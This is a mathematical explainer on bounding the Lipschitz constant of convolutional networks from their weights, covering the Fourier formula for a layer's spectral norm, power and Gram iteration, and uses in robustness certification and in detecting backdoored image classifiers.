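# Bounding the Lipschitz constant of convolutional neural networks from their weights alone

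## What a Lipschitz constant measures and why the weights can bound it

A Lipschitz constant limits how far a function's output can move when its input moves by a given amount. It measures how sensitive a neural network is to its input. If an image classifier has a small Lipschitz constant, a slight change to a photograph can change the classifier's scores only slightly. Convolutional neural networks process images by sliding small arrays of weights across them. Anyone who has the trained weights can compute an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant without running the network on any images. This is called a data-free bound. Engineers use it to guarantee that small disturbances of an image won't change a prediction, and to inspect networks whose training data they don't have.

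### The definition, and the case of a linear map

Distances here are Euclidean unless stated otherwise. The norm ‖x‖ of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the distance between two images is the norm of their pixel-by-pixel difference. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, read x′ as a disturbed copy of x, which makes L the largest possible ratio of output disturbance to input disturbance. The function 3x + 5 has the constant 3. The ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone, has the constant 1. The function x² has none on the whole number line, because its slope grows without limit.

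For a linear map with a bias, f(x) = Wx + b, two lines settle the matter:

f(x) − f(x′) = (Wx + b) − (Wx′ + b) = W(x − x′)

L = largest value of ‖Wz‖ / ‖z‖ over all z ≠ 0 = largest singular value of W

The bias cancels in the first line, and the quantity in the second is the spectral norm of W. W turns the sphere of all vectors of length 1 into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of its half-axes. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) stretches most along the direction (1, 1), which it sends to (3, 9), so its spectral norm is √90 / √2 = 6.71. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is cruder but doesn't require a search for the worst direction. Here it is √50 = 7.07. *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) notes that the spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, so the Frobenius norm is a bound that needs no data,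 though a weak one for large matrices.

A network is a chain of such maps with activation functions in between. If one function stretches distances at most twofold and the next at most threefold, the two in sequence stretch them at most sixfold, so multiplying the bounds on the layers gives a bound on the network. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove this rule for compositions in general and list the constants of the usual activation functions, which are 1 for ReLU and tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU. A chain of convolutions and ReLUs always has a finite Lipschitz constant. The standard attention layer of a transformer, the design behind language models, has no finite constant over all inputs because its sensitivity grows with the size of the input.

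### From the kernel to the layer matrix

A convolutional layer is also a linear map plus a bias, but software stores its weights in a compact array instead of the full matrix. The input is a stack of equally sized images called input channels; a colour photograph has three, for red, green and blue. The output is another stack, the output channels. To compute one output pixel, the layer takes a small window around the corresponding position in every input channel, multiplies each value in the window by a weight and adds up the products. It uses the same weights at every position. The array of weights is called the kernel and has four dimensions: output channels, input channels, height h and width w. The stride is the number of pixels the window moves from one output pixel to the next, and it is 1 unless stated otherwise.

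At the border, the window extends past the edge of the image. Most networks surround the image with zeros, which is called zero padding. Circular padding treats opposite edges of the image as joined, so a window leaving on the right re-enters on the left. Few practical networks use circular padding, but Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, describe it as an approximation to practical layers that has become standard in theoretical work because it makes the mathematics much easier.

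The layer matrix is the large matrix that carries out the convolution on a flattened image. For a one-dimensional "image" of four pixels and a kernel with three weights a, b, c, each output pixel is a times the left neighbour, plus b times the pixel itself, plus c times the right neighbour. The two kinds of padding give:

```
zero padding        circular padding

b  c  0  0          b  c  0  a
a  b  c  0          a  b  c  0
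0  a  b  c          0  a  b  c
0  0  a  b          c  0  a  b
```

The left matrix is constant along each diagonal, which makes it a Toeplitz matrix. In the right matrix, each row is the row above shifted one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front, which makes it circulant. The matrices differ only in two corner entries, but this changes the norm. With the weights 1, 2, 1, a uniform row of pixels (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (4, 4, 4, 4) under circular padding and (3, 4, 4, 3) under zero padding. The spectral norm is 4 with circular padding and 3.62 with zero padding.

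In two dimensions, the matrix consists of blocks arranged in a Toeplitz or circulant pattern, and each block has the same pattern inside. With several channels, each pair of output and input channels has one such matrix, and the layer matrix arranges them all in a grid. According to *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023), the choice of padding is crucial because the Fourier method that breaks a circulant layer matrix into small pieces does not work for a Toeplitz one.

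Building the layer's matrix and computing its largest singular value directly is difficult because the matrix is so large. *Fantastic Four* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) gives the example of a 64 × 3 × 7 × 7 kernel applied to a 224 by 224 colour image. The layer matrix has 802,816 rows and 150,528 columns. (The row count corresponds to a stride of 2, which leaves 112 by 112 output positions for each of the 64 channels. A stride of 1 would give four times as many rows.) The matrix has about 121 billion entries, which would take up some 480 gigabytes at four bytes each, all derived from 9,408 weights. A computer could store it in a sparse format, since each row has at most 3 × 7 × 7 = 147 nonzero entries. The decomposition is the greater obstacle. For an n by n image with m input and m output channels, Sedghi and colleagues estimate that the full singular value decomposition takes on the order of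 n⁶m³ operations, so doubling the side of the image multiplies the work by 64.

Practitioners have often avoided the problem by rearranging the kernel into an ordinary matrix, with one row per output channel, and taking the spectral norm of that matrix instead. The matrix is small, and its size does not depend on the image. But its norm can be smaller than the layer's, so it is not a safe upper limit. For the first layer of ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, the measurements of Singla and Feizi imply a norm of about 4.1 for the reshaped kernel, while the layer's exact norm is 15.92.

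### Exact constants, bounds and estimates

With some ingenuity, the exact Lipschitz constant can be computed for a single linear layer, but generally not for a whole network. A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Within any region of inputs where the same ReLUs are active, it acts as one matrix, the product of the layers' weight matrices with the rows of the inactive units set to zero. This matrix is the Jacobian, the table of the network's partial derivatives, and the Lipschitz constant is the Jacobian's largest norm over all regions. A network with 60 hidden units has up to 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) patterns of active and inactive units, although many of them never occur.

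Earlier work showed that computing the Euclidean constant exactly is NP-hard, which rules out an efficient general algorithm under standard assumptions. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, proved that even a rough approximation is hard for two other norms. If the exponential time hypothesis holds (roughly, that certain logic problems need exponential time), no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within a factor that grows almost as fast as network size.

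A network's reported "Lipschitz constant" may therefore be any of four things: the exact constant; a guaranteed upper bound, which can be too high but never too low; an estimate from a formula or a statistical fit, which can err in either direction; or an empirical estimate, the largest sensitivity found on actual inputs, which cannot exceed the constant over all inputs. Jordan and Dimakis computed all four for fully connected networks small enough for the exact constant to be found. One group of networks had 60 hidden units and distinguished handwritten ones from sevens; the other learned synthetic data. The norms were not Euclidean, but the comparison is still informative.

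| Kind of number | Method | Error, digit networks | Error, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact constant | LipMIP (integer programming) | 0% | 0% |
| Guaranteed upper bound | LipLP (a relaxation of LipMIP) | +39% | +362% |
| Guaranteed upper bound | Product of the layers' norms, rescaled | +213% | +997% |
| Estimate, either side | CLEVER (statistical fit to sampled gradients) | −37% | +28% |
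| Empirical estimate | Largest gradient at random test points | −42% | −33% |

The tightness ratio expresses such errors as the bound divided by the exact value, or by the best reference value if the exact one is unknown. A ratio of 1 means the bound is exact. The product of the layers' norms has ratios of 3.1 and 11.0 here. Computing it took less than a millisecond, while the exact method took 69 seconds on average for the digit networks.

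Sampling can underestimate a Lipschitz constant. For example, a function on the numbers from 0 to 1 that stays at zero up to 0.99 and then climbs with slope 100 has a Lipschitz constant of 100. Twenty random points have an 82% chance of all missing the steep part, in which case the empirical estimate is zero.

Papers classify SeqLip, a method that tightens the product of the layers' norms, in different ways. The comparisons by Jordan and Dimakis and by Bhowmick and colleagues list it as a heuristic, while Luo and colleagues list it among certified bounds. The disagreement probably comes from a maximisation inside the SeqLip formula. SeqLip gives a guaranteed upper bound if the maximisation is solved exactly, but not if it is solved by a greedy search, which can stop short of the maximum.

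A Lipschitz constant also depends on the set of inputs it covers. A global constant covers all pairs of inputs. A local one covers only pairs within some region, typically a small ball around a given image, and can never be larger than the global one. In the example above, the local constant between 0 and 0.9 is zero. The function x² has no global constant, but its local constant between −1 and 1 is 2. Bounds that use only the weights are global because there is no chosen input to define a region around, so they also cover images that no camera would produce.

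### What the weights include

"From the weights alone" means from everything stored in the model, including the kernels, the biases (which don't affect the bound) and the batch-normalization statistics. A batch-normalization layer rescales each channel. During training the scale depends on the current batch of images, but at inference it is fixed. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, write it as multiplication by γ / √(σ² + ε), where γ is a learned parameter, σ² a stored running average of the variance and ε a small constant. The layer is then linear and can be merged with the convolution before it. The factor can be large; it is about 5 for a channel with γ = 1 and a stored variance of 0.04. The variance was computed from training images, but calculating the bound requires only the stored number.

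Computing the bound also requires knowing the architecture: the order of the layers, the activation functions, the stride and the padding. The exact norm of a layer depends on the image size too, but computing it doesn't require any images.

### Certifying predictions and inspecting unfamiliar models

The first use is a certificate of robustness. A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Let M be the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others, taken before the final softmax step that turns scores into probabilities. If L is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, Tsuzuku and colleagues show that no perturbation of the image with a Euclidean norm below

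M / (√2 · L)

can change a correct prediction. The √2 arises because the margin compares two scores. The difference between two scores is the product of the score vector with a vector that has one entry of 1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere, and that vector has length √2. A perturbation of norm r can therefore lower the margin by at most √2 · L · r, and the prediction is safe as long as this is less than M. Finding M takes one run of the network on the image in question, while L is the same for every image.

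With a margin of 4 and L = 10, the certified radius is 0.28. With L = 1,000 it is 0.0028, which is less than one brightness step (1/255) in one pixel when pixel values run from 0 to 1. According to Tsuzuku and colleagues, earlier certificates from global constants were smaller than the usual discretization of images even for small networks. A local constant would permit a larger radius, but in an ordinarily trained network they attributed most of the loss in radius to the gap between the global constant and its upper bound, which was roughly a factor of 40.

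An estimate of L cannot guarantee a safe radius, even if it is usually close. If the estimate is 42% too low, as the one from sampled gradients was on the digit networks, the claimed radius is 1.7 times too large, and an attacker may find a successful perturbation inside it. Goodfellow (2018) made this objection to CLEVER in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, writing that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His example was gradient masking, where the gradients that a method can sample give little indication of how easily the network is fooled, so CLEVER reports a safe distance that is too large.

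The second use is inspecting a model obtained from someone else. An attacker who controls the training can plant a backdoor, so that the network behaves normally until a particular trigger pattern appears in the image. The recipient often has few or no clean images to test the model with. Zheng and colleagues use the weights to compute how sensitive each output channel is to the input, then remove the channels with unusually high sensitivity. Because their method compares channels within a layer, identifying the outliers correctly matters more than having a strict guarantee, and they accept the norm of a reshaped kernel as an approximation, although using it that way in a certificate of robustness would be an error.

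## The exact norm of a convolutional layer

With circular padding, an exact formula gives a convolutional layer's spectral norm without building the layer's huge matrix. A convolution can rescale and shift a wave but can't change its frequency, so the formula works out how much the layer amplifies each frequency separately and takes the largest value.

### Why waves keep their shape

If the pixel values in a row of n pixels with its ends joined follow a wave, the wave must complete a whole number of cycles. Its frequency t, the angle it advances from each pixel to the next, can therefore take only the n values 0, 2π/n, 4π/n, ..., 2π(n−1)/n. The complex exponential e^(itx), where x is the pixel's position, combines a cosine wave (its real part) and a sine wave (its imaginary part). It is convenient because moving along by one pixel multiplies it by e^(it).

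For this wave, a kernel with weights a, b, c gives:

output at x = a·e^(it(x−1)) + b·e^(itx) + c·e^(it(x+1))

= (a·e^(−it) + b + c·e^(it)) · e^(itx)

The output is the input wave multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on x, called the kernel's frequency response at t. Its absolute value is the factor by which the wave grows or shrinks, and its angle is the wave's phase shift.

Qing and Li (2026), in *Muon-C*, reach the same conclusion from symmetry. Shifting an image and then convolving it gives the same result as convolving it and then shifting it. Shifting a wave multiplies it by a number that depends on the shift, and no two frequencies have the same number for every shift. A convolution therefore can't mix frequencies. This is true whatever the weights are, so the same waves can be used for every convolution.

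For the kernel (1, 1, 1), the response is e^(−it) + 1 + e^(it) = 1 + 2 cos(t). On a row of four pixels it takes these values:

| Frequency t | Wave (real part) | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| π/2 | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1 |
| π | 1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 |
| 3π/2 | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1 |

The largest response is 3, at frequency zero, where the wave is a constant image and each output pixel is the sum of three equal values. The spectral norm is therefore 3. The response of −1 flips the sign of the alternating pattern without changing its size. As a check, the squares of the four responses add up to 12, as do the squared entries of the layer matrix, which contains twelve ones.

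The image that a kernel amplifies most isn't always constant. The edge-detecting kernel (−1, 2, −1) has the response 2 − 2 cos(t) at frequency t. It turns a constant image into zeros and amplifies an alternating pattern most, by a factor of 4. That pattern doesn't fit on a row of five pixels whose ends are joined, so the largest factor there is only 3.62. Yi (2020), in *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers*, describes the general case, in which the kernel determines one continuous function of frequency and the image size determines the frequencies at which to sample it.

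### Several channels

In a layer with several channels, the kernel holds a small matrix W_y for each position y in the window, with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. Suppose that every input channel carries a wave of the same frequency t, and let the vector v list the waves' amplitudes. The output channels then carry waves of that frequency with the amplitudes R(t)v, where

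R(t) = sum over y of W_y · e^(i t·y)

The frequency response is now a matrix that mixes channels. For an n by n image, the frequency t has a horizontal and a vertical component, so there are n² frequencies, each with its own matrix.

Any image is a sum of waves, and waves of different frequencies are perpendicular to each other, so their squared norms add up. With v_t for the amplitudes at frequency t and W for the layer matrix:

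‖x‖² = n² · sum over t of ‖v_t‖²

‖Wx‖² = n² · sum over t of ‖R(t)v_t‖² ≤ (largest ‖R(t)‖)² · ‖x‖²

The inequality becomes an equality for an image containing only the wave that the layer amplifies most, so the layer's spectral norm is the largest spectral norm among the frequency responses. Restricting the input to real images doesn't lower this norm, because when the weights are real, the responses at t and −t have the same spectral norm and the corresponding waves add up to a real image.

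Sedghi and colleagues proved the stronger result that the singular values of all the frequency responses, taken together, are exactly the singular values of the layer matrix. They first apply the Fourier transform to each channel, which makes every block of the layer matrix diagonal. They then sort the rows and columns by frequency instead of by channel, which gathers the nonzero entries into n² small matrices. Neither step changes the singular values.

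A small example shows why the channels have to stay together. Take two input and two output channels on a row of four pixels, with these kernels:

| | From input 1 | From input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | (1, 1, 1) | (−1, 1, −1) |
| To output 2 | (−1, 1, −1) | (1, 1, 1) |

The frequency response is a 2 × 2 matrix with 1 + 2 cos(t) on the diagonal and 1 − 2 cos(t) off the diagonal. The singular values of such a matrix are the absolute values of the sum and difference of its two distinct entries, here 2 and 4|cos(t)|.

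| Frequency t | Response, row by row | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, −1), (−1, 3) | 4, 2 |
| π/2 | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2, 0 |
| π | (−1, 3), (3, −1) | 4, 2 |
| 3π/2 | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2, 0 |

The layer's norm is 4. An input with 1 at every pixel of the first channel and −1 at every pixel of the second attains this norm, since the layer turns these values into 4 and −4. Each of the four kernels has norm 3, and the 2 by 2 matrix of these norms has norm 6. This is a valid bound on the layer's norm, but it is too high because the kernel (1, 1, 1) responds most to constant images and (−1, 1, −1) to alternating ones.

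### The algorithm and its cost

The calculation has four steps:

1. For each pair of output and input channels, pad the kernel with zeros to the size of the image.
2. Apply the two-dimensional fast Fourier transform to each padded array.
3. At each frequency, collect the results into a matrix with one row per output channel and one column per input channel.
4. Compute the singular values of all these matrices and take the largest.

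Sedghi and colleagues do this in two lines of NumPy. For a kernel in the order used here (output channels, input channels, height, width), the code is:

```
R = np.fft.fft2(kernel, (n, n), axes=(2, 3))
norm = np.linalg.svd(R.transpose(2, 3, 0, 1), compute_uv=False).max()
```

The padding leaves the kernel in a corner of the array instead of at the centre. This only shifts the output image, so it doesn't affect the singular values. If the kernel is larger than the image, however, NumPy crops the kernel without warning, so the user must first wrap the surplus weights round and add them in.

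With m input and m output channels, the transforms and decompositions together take on the order of n²m²(m + log n) operations, compared with n⁶m³ for decomposing the layer matrix directly. For 64 channels and a 56 by 56 image, the algorithm decomposes 3,136 matrices of size 64 by 64, which takes about ten million times less work than the direct decomposition. Many image classifiers halve the image's height and width and double the number of channels from one stage to the next. Each step doubles the work of the decompositions, so a layer with 512 channels on a 7 by 7 image takes eight times as much work as the one with 64.

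Senderovich, Bulatova and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* that memory can also be a problem. A 3 by 3 kernel with 64 input and output channels has 36,864 weights, but its responses for a 56 by 56 image are 12.8 million complex numbers, which take up about 100 megabytes in single precision.

*LFA applied to CNNs* (Van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl, 2025) timed both approaches on a layer with 16 channels. Decomposing the full matrix for a 32 by 32 image took more than 400 seconds. The Fourier method took 2.5 seconds for a 256 by 256 image, which has 64 times as many pixels.

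Papers disagree on whether the exact method is fast enough. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* calls it very slow, and *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) considers it impractical for large models. Sedghi and colleagues found it faster than the usual shortcut of decomposing the reshaped kernel. When they limited the norms after every training step on small images, 10,000 steps took 11,004 seconds with the exact method and 14,490 with the shortcut, probably because a graphics processor can handle many frequencies in parallel. Speed matters mostly during training, which repeats the calculation thousands of times. It is rarely an obstacle when checking a finished network once.

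### Closed forms for the maximum and sum norms

The maximum norm of an image is its largest absolute pixel value. It suits an attacker who may change every pixel, but only slightly. The sum norm adds up the absolute values of all pixels. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, give simple formulas for a layer's Lipschitz constant when one of these norms measures both input and output:

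- **Maximum norm:** for each output channel, add up the absolute values of all weights leading into it, and take the largest total.
- **Sum norm:** for each input channel, add up the absolute values of all weights leading out of it, and take the largest total.

For any matrix, the Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm is the largest sum of absolute values along a row. An input of ones and minus ones with the same signs as that row attains this value. In the layer matrix, each row computes one output pixel and contains every weight of that output channel exactly once. All rows of a channel therefore have the same sum, which can be computed directly from the kernel. The same method works for the sum norm with columns in place of rows, where each column corresponds to one input pixel. Neither formula requires searching for the worst direction, so a Fourier transform is unnecessary.

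Consider a layer with one input channel and two output channels, both with the kernel (1, 1, 1). Its Lipschitz constant is 3 in the maximum norm. In the sum norm it is 6, because each input pixel affects three pixels in each of the two outputs. The spectral norm is 3√2, about 4.24.

Border effects matter less here than for the spectral norm. With zero padding, the rows for border pixels lose some of their weights, but the largest row sum stays the same if the kernel fits inside the image, so the formulas remain exact. If the image is smaller than the kernel, the formulas may give only an upper bound. On a row of two pixels, the kernel (1, 1, 1) has a constant of 2 in the maximum norm, while the formula gives 3. The spectral norm is more sensitive because the wave that the layer amplifies most extends across the whole image, including the border. On four pixels, zero padding lowers the spectral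 norm of (1, 1, 1) from 3 to 2.62.

### Measurements on trained networks

Sedghi and colleagues applied their method to every convolutional layer with a kernel larger than 1 by 1 in a pretrained ResNet-v2, an image classifier. The layers nearest the input had the largest norms, and the first layer's singular values were much larger than those of the others. Most layers had at least 10,000 singular values of 1 or more, so these layers preserve or amplify a large family of patterns.

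In a 32-layer network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the layer norms were between 2.5 and 2.8. These are the norms of the convolutions alone. Both networks also contain batch-normalization layers, so a guaranteed bound has to use the merged kernels and may be quite different.

The decomposition also provides a way to reduce a layer's norm. Sedghi and colleagues cap the singular values at each frequency, transform the result back and crop it to the original kernel size. Cropping can raise the norm above the cap again, but they found that the norm often ended up close to the cap. They did this every 100 training steps on the CIFAR-10 network. A cap of 0.5 reduced the test error from 6.2% to 5.3%, while a cap of 0.1 increased it to 6.7%.

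### Making the exact calculation cheaper

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to use symmetry. For real weights, the responses at t and −t are complex conjugates, so they have the same singular values. According to *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023), this reduces the number of frequencies from n × n to n × (⌊n/2⌋ + 1). For a 56 by 56 image, this leaves 1,624 of the 3,136 matrices.

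Van Betteray and colleagues replace the fast Fourier transform with local Fourier analysis, a technique from the numerical solution of differential equations. They evaluate the sum for R(t) directly at each frequency. For a 3 by 3 kernel, the sum has nine terms regardless of image size, so the total number of operations falls to the order of n²m³, without the log n.

In practice the speedup is modest, because the singular value decompositions take most of the time. With 16 channels, the new method was 1.09 times as fast at n = 256 and 1.44 times as fast at n = 16,384, which is far larger than the images most networks process. Most of the time saved at the larger size came from the decompositions, which ran faster because the new method left the data in a more convenient order in memory.

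Reducing the number of channels saves more computation, because the computation grows with the cube of that number. Senderovich and colleagues write the layer as three successive convolutions: a 1 by 1 convolution that reduces the number of channels, a small core with the original window size, and a 1 by 1 convolution that expands the channels again. If the two outer convolutions are orthogonal (they preserve lengths within the reduced set of channels), the core has the same nonzero singular values as the whole layer. Halving the channels in the core reduces the computation for the decompositions by a factor of eight. The result is exact for the compressed layer, but compressing an ordinary trained kernel this way may change the network. Gram iteration instead keeps all the frequencies and replaces the decompositions with repeated matrix multiplications.

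### Layers with a known spectrum

Some layers are designed to have a known norm. *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (Trockman and Kolter, 2021) makes the response at every frequency orthogonal, so all the layer's singular values are 1. The method starts from an unrestricted response B, subtracts its conjugate transpose to get A = B − B*, and uses (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ as the new response. With a single channel, A is an imaginary number ia, and (1 − ia)/(1 + ia) always has absolute value 1. The method inverts a matrix at every frequency, and the resulting kernel can be as large as the image.

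In *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) build orthogonal kernels of a fixed size without a Fourier transform. One building block has two positions, with weight matrices N and I − N, where N projects onto some of the channels. If N selects the first of two channels, the block leaves that channel in place and shifts the other by one pixel, which preserves the norm. Applying convolutions in sequence multiplies their frequency responses, so a chain of these blocks also preserves the norm. Training on the large image collection ImageNet was about 10% slower than with unconstrained layers. The library *Orthogonium* (2026) offers these layers alongside others that only guarantee a norm of at most 1.

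In *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors*, Margaryan and Hamelryck (2026) make the norm easy to read, without fixing it, by storing each layer's frequency responses as its trainable parameters. With one channel, the norm is the largest absolute value stored; with several, it is the largest norm among the stored matrices. They tested a one-dimensional version in a small classifier that took 2,048 features from a frozen network. The classifier matched the 97.1% accuracy of a conventional one on CIFAR-10 with about a third of the weights (22,528 instead of 65,856) and had a much smaller Lipschitz bound. The formula requires circular padding, which can produce artifacts at the edges of images.

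Researchers have also used the decomposition to design optimizers. Muon, a recent training method, replaces each update of a weight matrix with a nearby matrix whose singular values are all about 1. For convolutions, the standard version does this to the reshaped kernel. *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (Boissin, Massena and colleagues, 2026) shows that the singular values of the resulting convolution remain widely spread. Correcting this did not consistently improve image classification.

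Qing and Li instead apply Muon to the frequency responses and do report gains in both image generation and classification. They use only as many frequencies as the kernel has positions, nine for a 3 by 3 kernel, so the response can be larger between those frequencies than at any of them. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (−1, 2, −1) has responses of 0, 3 and 3 on a grid of three frequencies, but its peak response is 4.

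## Computing the norm by iteration, from below and from above

Two iterative methods find a layer's spectral norm without a singular value decomposition. Power iteration repeatedly passes one image through the layer and approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. Gram iteration repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its own transpose and approaches the norm from above, so its result is an upper bound even if it stops early.

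### Power iteration on a convolution

Power iteration starts from a random input x of length 1. Each round applies the layer without its bias, applies the transpose, and rescales the result to length 1:

estimate = ‖Wx‖

next x = WᵀWx / ‖WᵀWx‖

Any input is a sum of components along the layer matrix's singular directions. Each round of the iteration multiplies each component by the square of its singular value, so the component with the largest singular value gradually dominates.

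Neither step requires building the layer matrix. As Gouk and colleagues point out, multiplying by W is an ordinary convolution, and multiplying by Wᵀ is a transposed convolution, which deep-learning software already uses to pass gradients backwards. Both operations use the layer's padding and stride, so the method measures the layer as the network uses it.

The kernel (1, 1, 1) on a row of four pixels with zero padding has an exact norm of 2.61803. Starting from (1, 1, 1, 1), the layer gives (2, 3, 3, 2), so the first estimate is √26 / 2 = 2.550. The kernel is symmetric, so the transpose is the same convolution, and applying it to (2, 3, 3, 2) gives (5, 8, 8, 5). The layer stretches this vector by a factor of 2.61800, just below the exact norm.

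Luo and colleagues call power iteration the standard way to estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant. *Plug-and-Play Methods Provably Converge with Properly Trained Denoisers* (Ryu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used it to train image denoisers that meet the conditions of a convergence proof. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (Farnia, Zhang and Tse, 2018) used it to limit layer norms while training on images altered to fool the network. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, this raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 under three kinds of attack by 9, 11 and 4 percentage points. Both groups ran only one iteration at a time to save computation, which is reasonable in training because a slightly low estimate only makes the limit a little looser than intended.

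### Why an unfinished run is too low

Power iteration returns ‖Wx‖ for one input x of length 1. The spectral norm is the largest value of ‖Wx‖ over all such inputs, so in exact arithmetic the result cannot exceed the norm.

For the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1 and a start with equal components, the estimates are 1.581, 1.955 and 1.997. The error shrinks about 16-fold per round, which is the fourth power of the ratio between the two singular values. If the singular values are 1 and 0.99 instead, the error takes about 57 rounds to shrink tenfold. If the method starts from (0, 1) on the first matrix, it always returns 1, because the input has no component along the direction that the matrix stretches most. A random start almost never lacks that component entirely, but the component can be very small, and the method then needs many extra rounds.

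Papers still treat such estimates as bounds. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) divides a kernel by its exact norm when the Fourier transform is practical and otherwise by a five-step power estimate, with a millionth added to the divisor. It states that the layer's norm is at most 1 in both cases. The power estimate doesn't guarantee this, since dividing the diagonal matrix above by 1.955, for example, leaves a norm of 1.023.

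The same problem affected a published comparison of bounds for ResNet18. One layer, with a 1 by 1 kernel, 256 input channels and 512 output channels, has a norm of 2.05. The bound by Singla and Feizi, which takes the norms of reshaped kernels, should be exact for a 1 by 1 kernel, but *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* reports a value of 2.03. Fifty rounds of power iteration weren't enough to compute the bound accurately. A certificate based on that value would give a radius about 1% too large.

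An estimate from below can still disprove a supposed upper bound. In the same comparison, a layer with 128 input and output channels had a Gram bound of 4.39 for circular padding. Power iteration with zero padding reached 4.41, so 4.39 can't be an upper bound for the zero-padded layer.

### Gram iteration

Gram iteration replaces a matrix G with G\*G, where G\* is the conjugate transpose (the ordinary transpose if the entries are real), and repeats. Let G_k be the matrix after k steps. The proof that every step gives an upper bound is short:

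‖G\*G‖ = ‖G‖², because the singular values of G\*G are the squares of those of G

‖G_k‖ = ‖G‖^(2^k), by repeating the first line k times

‖G_k‖ ≤ ‖G_k‖_F, because the spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm

‖G‖ ≤ ‖G_k‖_F^(1/2^k), by taking the root

For the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, the two methods close in on the norm from opposite sides:

| Steps | Diagonal of G_k | Gram bound | Power estimate |
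|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1 | 2.236 | 1.581 |
| 1 | 4, 1 | 2.031 | 1.955 |
| 2 | 16, 1 | 2.001 | 1.997 |
| 3 | 256, 1 | 2.000002 | 1.9998 |

Running both methods therefore gives an interval that contains the norm, provided that they use the same padding and stride.

In terms of the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ ..., the bound after k steps is

(σ₁^p + σ₂^p + ...)^(1/p), with p = 2^(k+1)

Each step doubles p, which squares the ratios (σᵢ/σ₁)^p that cause the error. Once these ratios are small, the number of correct digits roughly doubles per step. With singular values 1 and 0.99, nine steps reduce the error to about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Power iteration needs more than 300 rounds to match this when its starting vector has equal components along both singular vectors.

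Convergence is slower if the largest singular values are exactly equal. For the 2 by 2 identity matrix, successive bounds are 1.414, 1.189 and 1.091, so the error only about halves with each step. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* treats this as a special case. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, state quadratic convergence for every matrix, but the identity matrix is a counterexample. The upper bound still holds, and for a matrix with m singular values it is at most m^(1/p) times the norm. With 64 channels, it is at most 3.3% too high after six steps.

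Repeated squaring soon produces numbers too large for the computer. In the example, the entry 2 becomes 2¹²⁸ by the seventh step, which exceeds the largest single-precision number. The remedy is to divide the matrix by its Frobenius norm before each multiplication, keep a record of the divisors and undo their effect at the end. For one step on the example:

divide by √5 and multiply: the diagonal becomes 0.8, 0.2

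square root of the Frobenius norm: 0.908

undo the division: 0.908 × √5 = 2.031

Without the last line, the result would be below the true norm.

For a convolution with circular padding, Gram iteration replaces the singular value decomposition of each frequency response. The bound for the layer is the largest of the bounds for the individual frequencies. In NumPy:

```
D = np.fft.fft2(kernel, (n, n), axes=(2, 3)).transpose(2, 3, 0, 1)
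r = 0
for _ in range(steps):
    s = np.linalg.norm(D, axis=(2, 3), keepdims=True)
    r = 2 * (r + np.log(s))
    D = D / s
    D = D.conj().swapaxes(2, 3) @ D
f = np.linalg.norm(D, axis=(2, 3), keepdims=True)
bound = (f ** 0.5**steps * np.exp(r * 0.5**steps)).max()
```

The variable r accumulates the logarithms of the divisors. A frequency whose response is exactly zero would cause a division by zero, so the program has to skip it.

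### How the methods compare in practice

*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* compared the methods on 100 random matrices of size 2000 by 1000, with a singular value decomposition as the reference. Gram iteration converged in fewer than 15 steps every time. Power iteration needed between 90 and 5,000 steps because the largest singular values of a big random matrix lie close together. Power iteration's error also varied between runs on the same matrix because each run starts from a different random vector.

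| Method | Steps | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Power iteration | 10 | −3.3% |
| Power iteration | 100 | −0.14% |
| Power iteration | 1,000 | −0.00024% |
| Gram iteration | 10 | +0.00068% |
| Gram iteration | 11 | +0.0000047% |

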